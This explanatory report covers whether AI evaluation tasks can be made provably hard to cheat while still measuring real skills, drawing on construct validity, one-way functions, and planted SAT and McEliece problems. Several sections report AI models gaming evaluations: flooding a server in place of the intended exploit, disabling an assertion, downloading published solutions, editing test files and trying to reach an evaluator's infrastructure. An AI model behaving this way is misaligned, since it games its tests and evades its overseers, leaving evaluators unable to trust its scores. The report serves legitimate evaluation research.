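# Provably cheat-resistant AI evaluation tasks and whether they measure real skills

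## What does an evaluation task measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers consult the results before they release a model, governments use them to judge whether it could help someone attack a network, and buyers use them to choose between products. An evaluation is made up of tasks. Each evaluation task has a problem, an environment in which the system works on it, and a scorer, which is the program or person that turns the system's output into a pass, a fail or a number. Systems sometimes pass without doing the work the task is meant to test, for instance by finding the answer online or by submitting something that the scorer accepts but that doesn't solve the problem.

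Cryptography offers a partial remedy. Evaluators can build some tasks that a system can pass only by solving them or by breaking an assumption that modern encryption relies on. But these tasks tend to be puzzles about keys and codes, which are rarely what people want to evaluate. Can a task be provably hard to cheat on and still measure a skill that matters outside the test? Does the answer differ between useful skills, such as software engineering, and dangerous ones, such as breaking into real networks?

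### The parts of a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each problem starts from an "issue", a bug report or feature request that a developer on the project later resolved.

The problem is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The environment is a snapshot of the project's code from before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines, plus whatever tools the evaluator allows. In 2023 the models received only a selection of files, but evaluators now often give an AI agent a command line and sometimes internet access. The system submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The scorer applies the patch, runs a set of tests hidden from the system, and records a pass only if every test succeeds. Some of these tests fail on the old code and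 pass once the issue is fixed. The others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch breaks nothing else.

A recorded pass tells the evaluator only that this patch made these tests succeed. To conclude that the system can do software engineering, the evaluator also has to show that the patch really fixes the issue, that the system arrived at it by engineering rather than copying, and that issues like these are a fair sample of an engineer's work. Jimenez and colleagues settled the first point by definition, since they count an issue as resolved when all the tests pass, and argued for the third on the grounds that the material is realistic. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), describes the general pattern as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, then to a metric, and then to a claim about the phenomenon.

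In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, reviewers found tests that checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass.

### Construct validity and its two threats

Psychologists have worked on this inference for decades, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity concerns how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute.

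Construct validity becomes an issue when no outside criterion and no defined body of content fully captures the quality being tested, such as the ability to do software engineering or to break into networks. Other tests don't need it. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks does not care about skill with blocks, so a correlation between block scores and later job performance is enough. If the test is a sample of the job itself, the employer needs to show that the sample is a good one.

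Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating needs no further justification, but a tester who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the student's finances should give a different result. The tester then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety explanation. X barely correlates with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. No single correlation is conclusive, but the tester can be more confident in the anxiety explanation as the evidence against its rivals accumulates.

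Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later treated construct validity as the whole of validity. *Validity* (Messick, 1989) defines validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on test scores. Validity therefore applies to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. For example, a bug-fixing score might be good evidence that a model can repair small faults in Python libraries but poor evidence that it could replace an engineer.

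Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two ways for the interpretation to fail and holds that both occur in every assessment. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. SWE-bench provides an example. The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review patches by AI agents. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in maintainers' decisions. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human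 contributor would, so METR does not treat this gap between passing the tests and writing code the project would accept as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The gap is still large, and it can arise without any cheating.

The second threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in score that come from something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when poor readers who know their history do badly on an exam written in difficult prose, or raise them, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test happens to have practised the piece already.

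Both directions appear in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human experts had screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one problem whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue text never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning included a recollection that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Tests that require unstated names therefore favor a model that has seen the fix over an engineer who hasn't.

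A shortcut is a form of this second threat, specifically undue ease, because it raises the score for a reason unrelated to the skill. An unrepresentative task suffers from the first threat. Closing every shortcut would rule out one family of rival explanations for a pass, which is valuable, but it would not make a narrow task more representative of the skill.

### Whose intention counts

An intended solution passes a task by using the skill the evaluator wants to measure, and a shortcut is any way of passing without using that skill. An intended solution need not match the reference answer. For example, Jimenez and colleagues accept any patch that passes, however different it is from the original developer's.

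Whether a solution is a shortcut therefore depends on the construct. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a benchmark in which an agent had to exploit a specific, publicly known flaw in a server's software. One task called for a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent the server an unending stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a pass because it checked only whether the server was down. This was a shortcut because CAISI wanted to know whether the model could exploit the flaw, but it would have been a valid solution in a test of whether the model could knock a server offline by any means.

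Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), written for CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. The *Background* to that work from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, holds that only the violation of the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, not whether the model broke an explicit rule in the prompt or whether it understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome. This seems right, because a score raised by an honest misunderstanding misleads its reader as much as one raised by deceit.

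Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a different standard. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut or workaround. This definition suits AISI, which also wants to know whether people can trust a model to stay within bounds, but it doesn't always identify which scores are valid. It counts a model as cheating if it tries to break into the scoring system and fails, even though the score is still sound. It also leaves out a model that reproduces a fix from its training data, since no rule forbids that, although the resulting score is worthless as a measure of engineering. Because this report is concerned with what scores mean, it defines "shortcut" by the evaluator's intent, so reproducing a memorized fix counts as one.

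### Four kinds of shortcut

The crudest shortcut is guessing. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right one time in four, but longer answers are much harder to guess. Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the contestant must extract a secret string, the "flag", from a piece of software. CAISI found that every model it compared had tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 challenges, usually by combining words and clues from the prompt, but none of the guesses worked.

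Leaked answers are a bigger worry for any benchmark that draws on public material. Answers can leak before the test. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it checked could reproduce the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Models can also find answers during the test. GPT-5, with internet access, downloaded a competitor's write-up of a Cybench challenge and searched it for the characters that flags begin with. CAISI's staff once found a solution string in a configuration file that agents could open.

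A system can also find an unintended solution inside the task, using only what the task provides but not doing what the task intended. Flooding the server is one example. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a line of code that halts the program when something is wrong). The issue suggested removing duplicate entries, but the model disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

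The fourth kind is tampering, in which the system interferes with the scorer or the surrounding environment. In CAISI's logs, models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scorer restores those files before grading. In a more alarming case, a configuration error had made an AISI cyber evaluation impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Tampering differs from an unintended solution in that it targets the apparatus that judges the work rather than the work itself. Disabling a check in the test file is tampering, while disabling a check in the project's code is an unintended solution.

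Closing one of these routes may leave the others open. For example, a longer flag prevents guessing but doesn't prevent the use of a write-up published online. Any claim that a task is hard to cheat on is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which routes it covers.

### How strong is the claim?

Such claims also differ in strength. The weakest is that nobody has found an exploit. AISI's staff read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes, and report that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated without their noticing. The qualification is warranted. AISI also runs an automated monitor over its transcripts, and treats the monitor's counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds because it may miss cases.

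A claim of this kind can also go out of date. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on problems from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to be cheating by reproducing newer versions of the code. Less than three years later, OpenAI found leaked fixes in every frontier model it tested. Both findings may well be correct, since the two groups tested different models.

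A stronger claim is that exploits are infeasible if some assumption holds. Suppose the evaluator picks a random key of 128 binary digits and publishes only its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the key. The task is to find the key, and the scorer checks each submission by hashing it and comparing the result with the published fingerprint. A system that reads every file the scorer uses will find only the fingerprint. If the hash is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs, then any method of recovering the key from the fingerprint within a realistic computing budget has only a tiny chance of success. That includes methods nobody has thought of yet, which reading transcripts could not rule out. However, mathematicians have never proved that one-way functions exist, and confidence in particular ones comes from long, unsuccessful attempts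 to break them.

The strongest claim needs no assumption about what is hard to compute, because it rests on counting. It applies when the hash is also withheld, so that nothing the system can see depends on the key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), all equally likely, so a system that makes *k* different guesses finds the right one with probability *k*/2¹²⁸. For a trillion guesses, that is about 3 in 10²⁷, regardless of the system's ability or hardware. If the hash is published, the argument no longer holds, because a computer without limits could check every key against the hash. The key's secrecy then depends entirely on the assumption about the hash.

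However, the counting argument limits only blind guessing. If nothing visible depends on the secret, nobody can solve the task, so a real challenge has to give a competent solver some way to get the secret. In a capture-the-flag challenge with a random flag, the argument limits an agent that guesses without ever reaching the flag, but not one that finds the flag in a stray configuration file.

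## How can a task be proved hard to cheat, and what exactly does the proof say?

Cryptographers have long had to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which they can't do by trying known attacks. Kamara (2017) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Cryptography* that there is no way to test whether a cryptographic algorithm is secure, and that many systems believed to be highly secure turned out to be completely broken. Cryptographers therefore define a contest with exact rules and try to prove a limit on anyone's chance of winning it.

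### The security game

*Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes an attack game between an adversary and a challenger. The challenger follows fixed rules, and the adversary may do anything the rules allow. A security definition names a winning event and a target probability, and a system meets the definition if no efficient adversary can make the event's probability differ noticeably from the target. If the adversary has to tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted, the target is 1/2, because a random guess is right half the time. If it has to recover a key, the target is practically 0.

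Recovering a 128-bit key from its hash is a game of this kind. The evaluator is the challenger, the AI system that receives the hash is the adversary, and passing the task means winning the game.

A task is shortcut-hard for a class of solvers *C*, a computing budget *t* and a probability *ε* if every solver in *C* that uses at most *t* steps passes with probability at most *ε*. The probability covers the evaluator's random choices in generating the task and any the solver makes. The definition includes a budget because an unlimited computer could try every key, and *ε* must be above zero because a solver can always guess correctly by luck.

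Defining the class *C* is the hard part. An evaluator wants it to contain every shortcut, but neither "shortcut" nor "skill" has a mathematical definition, so the evaluator has to describe *C* by what a solver can see and do, for example "every program that receives the hash and nothing else that depends on the key". An agent that reads the key in a stray configuration file isn't in that class, so the bound doesn't apply to it. The class can also be too wide for the evaluator's purposes, because a bound on every program that sees only the hash applies to honest, highly skilled solvers as well as to cheats.

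Textbook definitions often replace concrete numbers with a security parameter *n*, such as the length of the key. They call an adversary efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in *n*, and a probability negligible if it eventually falls below 1 divided by every polynomial in *n* as *n* grows. Kamara explains that the threshold is set there because an efficient attacker can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a negligible chance repeated that many times still adds up to a negligible chance.

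This is convenient for theorems, but an evaluator has to pick a specific *n*. For example, an attack might run for *n*³ minutes and succeed with probability 2⁴⁰/2ⁿ, which is negligible. At *n* = 40 it always succeeds, after about six weeks. At *n* = 50 it takes three months and works about one time in a thousand. At *n* = 500 it takes more than 200 years and has essentially no chance. The same theorem covers all three cases, so "provably hard" means little for an evaluation without specific values of *t* and *ε*.

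### Hard problems that come with their answers

An evaluator who poses a hard problem needs to know that it has an answer, and the easiest way to be sure is to choose the answer first. The evaluator must do this without making the answer easy for everyone else to find, which is possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

A one-way function *f* is easy to compute, but given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, note that no cryptographic task, such as encryption or electronic signatures, is possible without such functions. Hardness on random inputs matters because a function that was hard to invert only on a few rare inputs would be useless to an evaluator, who would have to find those inputs first.

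*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) gives both halves of the argument for "exactly when". Suppose a one-way function *f* exists. The evaluator picks a random *x*, publishes *y* = *f*(*x*), and asks for any input that *f* turns into *y*. This problem is hard, but the evaluator already has a solution, *x*.

Now suppose instead that someone has a generator that turns random bits into a hard problem and its solution. Consider the function that takes the random bits and outputs only the problem. It is easy to compute by running the generator and discarding the solution. If it were also easy to invert, a solver could take the published problem, find bits that produce it, and run the generator on them to get a solution. Those bits might differ from the evaluator's, but the solution would still fit the problem. Since the problems are hard, nobody can do this efficiently,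 so the function is one-way.

Any generator that produces hard problems along with their solutions therefore contains a one-way function, whether or not its designer intended it. "Hard" means that no efficient algorithm can feasibly solve the problems. A task that is only too difficult for today's AI models doesn't need a one-way function, but it may have an easy method that nobody has noticed.

Impagliazzo describes the possibilities as five worlds, any of which might be the real one. He illustrates them with a teacher called Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can later show to the class.

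In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds, so any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Grouse can't stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn the method of checking an answer into a method of finding one. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as much work as solving it. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve. In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to generate but one-way functions don't exist, so Grouse can stump Gauss but won't have an answer to show the class.

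Minicrypt has one-way functions, so Grouse can finally stump Gauss. Cryptomania also has public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret while others listen. Grouse and a favourite pupil can choose a problem by talking aloud in class, and both will know the answer, but Gauss won't, even though he heard every word.

Only Minicrypt and Cryptomania allow an evaluator to generate hard problems with known answers. An evaluator in Pessiland could still pose hard problems and check submissions, but if every system failed on a problem, the evaluator might not know whether it had a solution.

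The known ways of reaching a shared secret in Cryptomania depend on a trapdoor, secret information that makes an otherwise infeasible problem easy. In RSA encryption, for example, the receiver publishes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to the power *e* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out a second exponent that reverses the encryption.

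With the primes 11 and 13, *N* is 143. If *e* is 7, the reversing exponent is 103, because 7 × 103 = 721 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120. The message 2 becomes 2⁷ = 128, and 128¹⁰³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 143, which recovers the message. Anyone can factor 143, so this example protects nothing, but factoring an *N* of 2,048 bits is far harder. Unlike a planted answer, a trapdoor also lets an evaluator solve instances that somebody else composed.

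### What the proof depends on

Nobody has proved that the real world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, so proofs of security are conditional. They are usually reductions. *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* describes a reduction as showing that an attacker who breaks the scheme could be used as part of an algorithm that breaks the underlying assumption.

For the hashed key, the reduction takes a single step. If an AI system passes the task 1% of the time within its budget, then anyone can invert the hash 1% of the time within the same budget by presenting a hash value to the system as the evaluation task and using its submission. This is impossible if the hash is one-way, so in that case no such system exists.

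The reduction works only if someone who doesn't know the key can recreate everything the system sees during the real task. If the real environment contains a file with the key in it, that person can't recreate the file, and the proof fails. An encrypted backup of the key would need a separate argument. The game also assumes that the challenger reports the result honestly, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that can overwrite the scorer's verdict. An evaluator can use such a proof to identify exactly what to check in the environment, but the checking itself is ordinary engineering.

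The assumption that one-way functions exist is unproven, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it as a long-standing open question whether P ≠ NP would be enough to give one-way functions. The obstacle is that P ≠ NP requires only that every efficient algorithm fail on some inputs, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random ones.

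Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason why factoring should be intractable. People believed it was intractable because more than twenty years of intense research had produced no good method. But existing methods had greatly improved in that time, and an early guess at a safe key size had recently turned out to be wrong. Researchers had also just shown that a quantum computer, if anyone could build one, would factor numbers efficiently. AI systems may now add to these doubts, and *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests how well language models attack real ciphers.

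Kamara warns that the name "provable security" can mislead people outside the field into thinking that a scheme is simply secure, and mentions "reductionist security" as an alternative. Such a proof usually establishes security relative to a definition, a model of the adversary and an assumption. In an evaluation, the adversary model seems the most likely of these to fail, because misplacing a file is a routine mistake, while a break in a well-studied hash would be major news among cryptographers.

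### Guessing a hashed target

A hashed target shows only the hash of the correct answer, so anyone can check a guess but nobody can read the answer from it. The protection this gives depends on the number of possible answers.

The calculation is simplest if the hash is an ideal random function, which Kamara describes as an oracle that returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value when an input is repeated. The hash of the secret then gives no hint about the secret, so a solver can only feed guesses into the oracle and compare the outputs with the hash. If the secret consists of *k* random bits, each guess is right with probability 1/2ᵏ. The probability that at least one of *q* guesses is right is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is *q*/2ᵏ.

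For a 128-bit secret and a trillion guesses, this gives a chance of 3 in 10²⁷, the same as when the evaluator withholds the hash, even though the solver can now test guesses in private. A machine that made a trillion guesses a second for a century would still have a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁷. A wrong string could also pass if it happened to have the same hash as the secret, but with a 256-bit hash the chance of that over a trillion guesses is about 1 in 10⁶⁵.

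Real hash functions are short public programs, not ideal functions, so the bound holds for them only as long as nobody finds a better method than running the program on one guess after another.

The bound also depends on *k* being the amount of randomness in the secret, which can be far smaller than the secret's length. Suppose the answer to a chemistry question is one of 20,000 known compounds, and the evaluator publishes the hash of the compound's name. A solver with the list can hash every name on a laptop and find the match in well under a second, without using any chemistry. In the formula, 2ᵏ is 20,000, so *k* is about 14.3, and the bound reaches 1 at 20,000 guesses. If some compounds are likelier answers than others, the solver can try those first and will usually finish sooner.

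The same thing happens in encryption. Kamara notes that if a message encrypted with the simplest version of RSA can only be one of a few, an attacker can encrypt each candidate with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted message. A longer hash would not help with either problem. A deliberately slow hash helps a little, but at one second per guess, trying all 20,000 compounds would take only about five and a half hours. This limits how useful hashed answer keys are for questions about hazardous knowledge, where evaluators would like to publish a test without its answers.

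### Planting a solution in a factoring problem

In a hashed-target task, the solver only has to find the secret. In a planted problem, the evaluator chooses a solution and builds a computational problem around it. This problem can look more like the work people use computers for.

Hen (2026), in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, does this with satisfiability problems, known as SAT. A SAT problem is a long list of simple logical conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. The task is to find values that satisfy all of the clauses at once. Hen's aim was to test SAT solvers, programs built for this kind of search, on problems with a known answer. The construction goes as follows:

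1. Choose two primes, *p* and *q*, with up to *d* binary digits each, and multiply them to get *N*.
2. Treat the digits of *N* as known and the digits of *p* and *q* as unknown variables.
3. Write out the long multiplication in binary. Each digit of *p* meets each digit of *q*, and their product is 1 only if both are 1.
4. Add up each column two entries at a time. The sum is 1 if exactly one of the two entries is 1. The carry is 1 if both are, and it moves to the next column.
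5. When a column has a single entry left, fix that entry to the matching digit of *N*.
6. Simplify the conditions, and translate them into the format that SAT solvers read.

Any values that satisfy every condition encode two numbers whose product is *N*. Hen works through 143, which is 10001111 in binary. The last column contains only the product of the two final digits, which must equal 1, so both factors are odd. The next column requires that exactly one factor have a 1 in its second-to-last place, and the column after that requires the same of the third-to-last place. Simplifications like these cut the problem from 168 variables to 29 and from 552 clauses to 102. Two solutions remain, 11 × 13 and 13 × 11. If the primes have different lengths, the solution is unique because only one order fits.

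Hen then ran two leading SAT solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, on random instances with *d* from 8 to 27. The median runtime roughly doubled with each extra digit, reaching about 10⁴ seconds, or nearly three hours, at 27 digits. Both solvers slowed at almost the same rate, which suggests to Hen that the difficulty comes from the structure of multiplication and not from quirks of either solver.

An evaluator can adjust the size of this task, but a large instance may still be easy to solve. By Hen's formulas, a 27-bit instance has about 490,000 variables and 1.7 million clauses before simplification, all describing one number, *N*, of at most 54 bits (around 10¹⁶). A solver that recognises the multiplication and recovers *N* can ignore the clauses and look for a factor by trial division. The smaller prime is below 2²⁷, about 134 million, so testing only odd numbers takes at most 67 million divisions,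 which an ordinary processor can do in about a second. Simplification folds the bits of *N* into the remaining clauses, so recovering *N* may take some reverse engineering, but Hen has published the software that generates the problems.

If the evaluator wants to measure skill at solving satisfiability problems, trial division is a shortcut about 10,000 times faster than the intended solution. Hen's runtimes show that the problems are hard for one family of algorithms. But shortcut-hardness requires them to be hard for every algorithm in the class, and any realistic class includes trial division.

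Hen cautions that the hardness of factoring doesn't automatically carry over to a particular SAT encoding. Part of it does here, because anyone can write down the formula from *N* alone, so a fast solver for these formulas could also factor quickly. Conversely, anyone who can recover *N* and factor it can solve the formula. The formulas are therefore about as hard as factoring, and the doubling with each digit is a fact about SAT solvers.

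*Factoring semi-primes with (quantum) SAT-solvers* (2019) also supports this reading. It found that the runtime of SAT solvers on such formulas grows about as fast as that of trial division, with a large overhead, and that the solvers are far slower than methods based on number theory. The best general method for large numbers is the number field sieve. According to *On speeding up factoring with quantum SAT solvers* (2019), its conjectured running time is about exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)), apart from a correction that shrinks as *N* grows.

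For a 2,048-bit *N*, that comes to very roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps. If Hen's doubling continued up to the 1,024-bit prime factors of such a number, SAT solvers would need 2⁹⁹⁷ times as long as they did at 27 bits. An evaluator who judged the task's security by the SAT solvers would overstate it by a factor hundreds of digits long.

### Planting a solution with McEliece

Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues wanted test problems for quantum computers and other optimisation hardware, and worried about backdoors of this kind (*Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, 2023). Several earlier ways of planting solutions have such backdoors. One joins small solved problems into a large one, and a close look may reveal the pieces. Another uses systems of equations that fix whether the number of ones among certain variables is odd or even. These are very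 hard for local search, which changes a few variables at a time and looks for improvements, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves them directly. A third relies on the Merkle–Hellman encryption scheme, which attackers can break by studying the public key.

Mandrà and colleagues used the 1978 McEliece cryptosystem, which is based on error-correcting codes. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage in transit. The private key consists of a code with a fast repair method, a random operation that mixes the message bits, and another that shuffles the positions of the encoded bits. The public key combines all three into a single table of zeros and ones. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover the original code from that table.

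To plant a solution, the evaluator picks a message, encodes it with the public key and flips a fixed number of bits at random. Whoever holds the private key can undo the shuffle, repair the errors and unmix the message, while everyone else has to search for the message whose encoding is closest to the damaged string. Only one message is closest, because the number of flipped bits stays within what the code can correct. Mandrà and colleagues then rewrite this search as an Ising problem, a model from physics whose variables are each +1 or −1. The goal is to find the arrangement of values with the lowest energy, which is the planted message.

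A solver who recognises where the problem came from gains much less here than with Hen's 54-bit numbers. The instance contains the public key and the damaged string, the same information a codebreaker attacking McEliece would have. Decades of failed attempts to break the cryptosystem are therefore evidence that the planted problem is hard.

The experiments show again that results from one family of algorithms can be misleading. Mandrà and colleagues ran parallel tempering, one of the most effective local-search methods, on messages of 16 to 28 bits. Its runtime doubled with each additional bit, so it scaled no better than trying every possible message. They compared it with Stern's algorithm, a well-known attack on McEliece that picks a set of positions at random, assumes that almost none of them contain errors, and solves the resulting linear equations.

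Even at 16 bits, Stern's algorithm was about 100 times faster than parallel tempering. In tests on larger instances, its runtime in the hardest cases grew as 2 to the power 0.061*L*, where *L* is the length of the encoded string. At *L* = 512, the longest length tested, the exponent is about 31, even though the messages had up to 404 bits. Someone who had tested only parallel tempering would have concluded that these instances were far too hard to solve.

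The size should be set by the best known attack. Classic McEliece is a modern version of the scheme, and its smallest proposed parameters use 3,488-bit encoded strings. Mandrà and colleagues estimate that Stern's algorithm would need about 2¹⁶⁰ operations at that size, which would take Frontier, a supercomputer capable of more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, over 10²² years. This large margin applies only to known attacks, and researchers have already found modest improvements on Stern's algorithm.

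At that size, however, nobody passes, because the bound applies to honest experts as well as cheats. The same is true of Hen's formulas once the primes are large enough to make factoring infeasible. Every system scores zero, so the evaluator can't tell a strong one from a weak one.

Smaller instances can be solved, but then it is less clear what a pass means. Mandrà and colleagues estimate that an instance requiring about 2⁶⁴ operations to break would take their version of Stern's algorithm around 20,000 processor-days. A system that solved it would have either used a great deal of computing power to run a known attack or found a better one. Either would be a shortcut if the evaluator wanted to measure general skill at optimisation, though finding a better attack would be impressive in a test of codebreaking.

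## Why would a hardness proof pull a task away from real skills?

The factoring and McEliece problems are either too large for anyone to solve or small enough to break with a known attack. These could be two unlucky examples, or tasks with hardness proofs could end up far from real work for a general reason. The case for a general reason combines work from cryptography, SAT solver research, the psychology of expertise and economics. None of that work makes the whole argument, though Hen comes close when he writes that realistic structure, adjustable size and checkable answers are "difficult to satisfy within a single framework".

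### The gap between skill and shortcut

Suppose every solver can use at most *B* units of computation. In a useful test, the intended solution must require no more than *B*, and every shortcut must require more. Inverting a one-way function fails the first requirement because every method, including an expert's, requires more than *B*.

A hardness proof can't separate the expert from the cheat if both have the same information. An AI model is a program, so a skilled model that passes within the compute budget is an efficient program that passes. A bound that rules out every program with that budget and information would therefore be false. The evaluator could instead set the budget just above what the most efficient possible method needs, so that no one can pass with less. But then anyone who knows that method can pass just by running it.

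Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, designed tasks of this kind to deter junk email. The sender's computer has to evaluate a "pricing function" of each message before sending it. The evaluation takes a moderate amount of work, and doing many together saves almost nothing per message, but the recipient can check each result quickly. In one of their examples, the computation takes 10 seconds and the check takes a hundredth of a second.

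A sender in Dwork and Naor's scheme can't avoid the work, but doing it shows only that a computer ran a known procedure. They say the computation has no use except deterrence. They also note that in 1992 there was almost no theory of moderately hard functions, although there was one for one-way functions. An evaluator who wants a task to take an expert a day and a cheat at least a month needs a proof of moderate hardness, which is less familiar.

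The other option is for the skilled solver to have more information, in the form of a trapdoor. One of Dwork and Naor's functions takes about 2ᵏ attempts without the trapdoor and about *k* multiplications with it. At their suggested *k* of 10, that is roughly a thousand attempts against ten multiplications. In their email system, a central authority gives the trapdoor to trusted agents. An evaluator can't hand it out, because the task would then be trivial, so the solver has to obtain it by using the skill.

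### A secret behind the skill

Capture-the-flag challenges work this way, because only someone who breaches the system should be able to read the flag. For a flag of *k* random bits and at most *q* guesses, the guessing bound gives

P(pass) ≤ P(the flag reaches the solver) + *q*/2ᵏ.

With a long flag, the last term is negligible, so a pass means that the flag almost certainly reached the solver. The evaluator needs separate evidence that only a breach of the particular software used could have released it.

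*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks of this kind, built from real vulnerabilities in widely used programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code on the target. In most tasks, the vulnerable program runs with almost no privileges, and a small helper program with full privileges can read the flag. The agent is supposed to reach the helper only by taking control of the vulnerable program. The environment generates the flag dynamically, so an agent can't have memorized it.

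Wang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the agent captures the flag and an AI judge, after reading the record of the attempt, finds that the agent exploited the flaw it was given. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, and 157 of those attempts passed the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 passed. Across all seven models, 369 of 575 such attempts passed, or 64%, with individual models ranging from 36% to 83%. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually come across a more powerful one nearby. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for new ones.

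These attempts took real hacking skill, and Wang and colleagues count them as an important sign of capability. They are intended solutions if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into the program, but shortcuts if the evaluator wants to know whether it can exploit one specific flaw. Capturing the flag doesn't show which of the two happened, so the evaluator has to rely on the judge. On 58 attempts labelled by human experts, a judge using GPT-5.5 matched all the labels, and one using Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56. That accuracy is good, but it is an experimental result and isn't guaranteed to hold for future agents.

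In older challenges, agents often get flags without any hacking. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks and traced the origin of 1,056 recovered flags. The agent had carried out an attack in 72.9% of cases. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that it had worked out the flag in its reasoning. For the remaining 16.2%, about 170 flags, there was no evidence of either.

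The challenge had exposed the flag directly in 151 of these cases. The model had remembered the flag or looked it up in 17, and the reviewers attributed one to a lucky guess. Fresh random flags, the part of the design that evaluators can prove secure, would have stopped the guess and the 17 but not the 151, so they address only a small part of the problem. AI judges did most of this sorting, and security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place. Errors at that rate could change the exact count, but exposure would still be by far the most common route.

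### Sampling and checking real work

A hardness proof limits the chance of cheating on problems that come from a known random process. A hashed key comes from such a process, but nobody can specify the process that produces next year's software bugs or research questions.

Hardness can't be proved for tasks sampled at random from a fixed public collection, such as the issues in SWE-bench. A small program containing a table of all the answers would pass every time, so no upper bound on the pass rate can hold for every program. The evaluator needs fresh problems, and a proof requires them to come from a generator whose behavior is fully specified.

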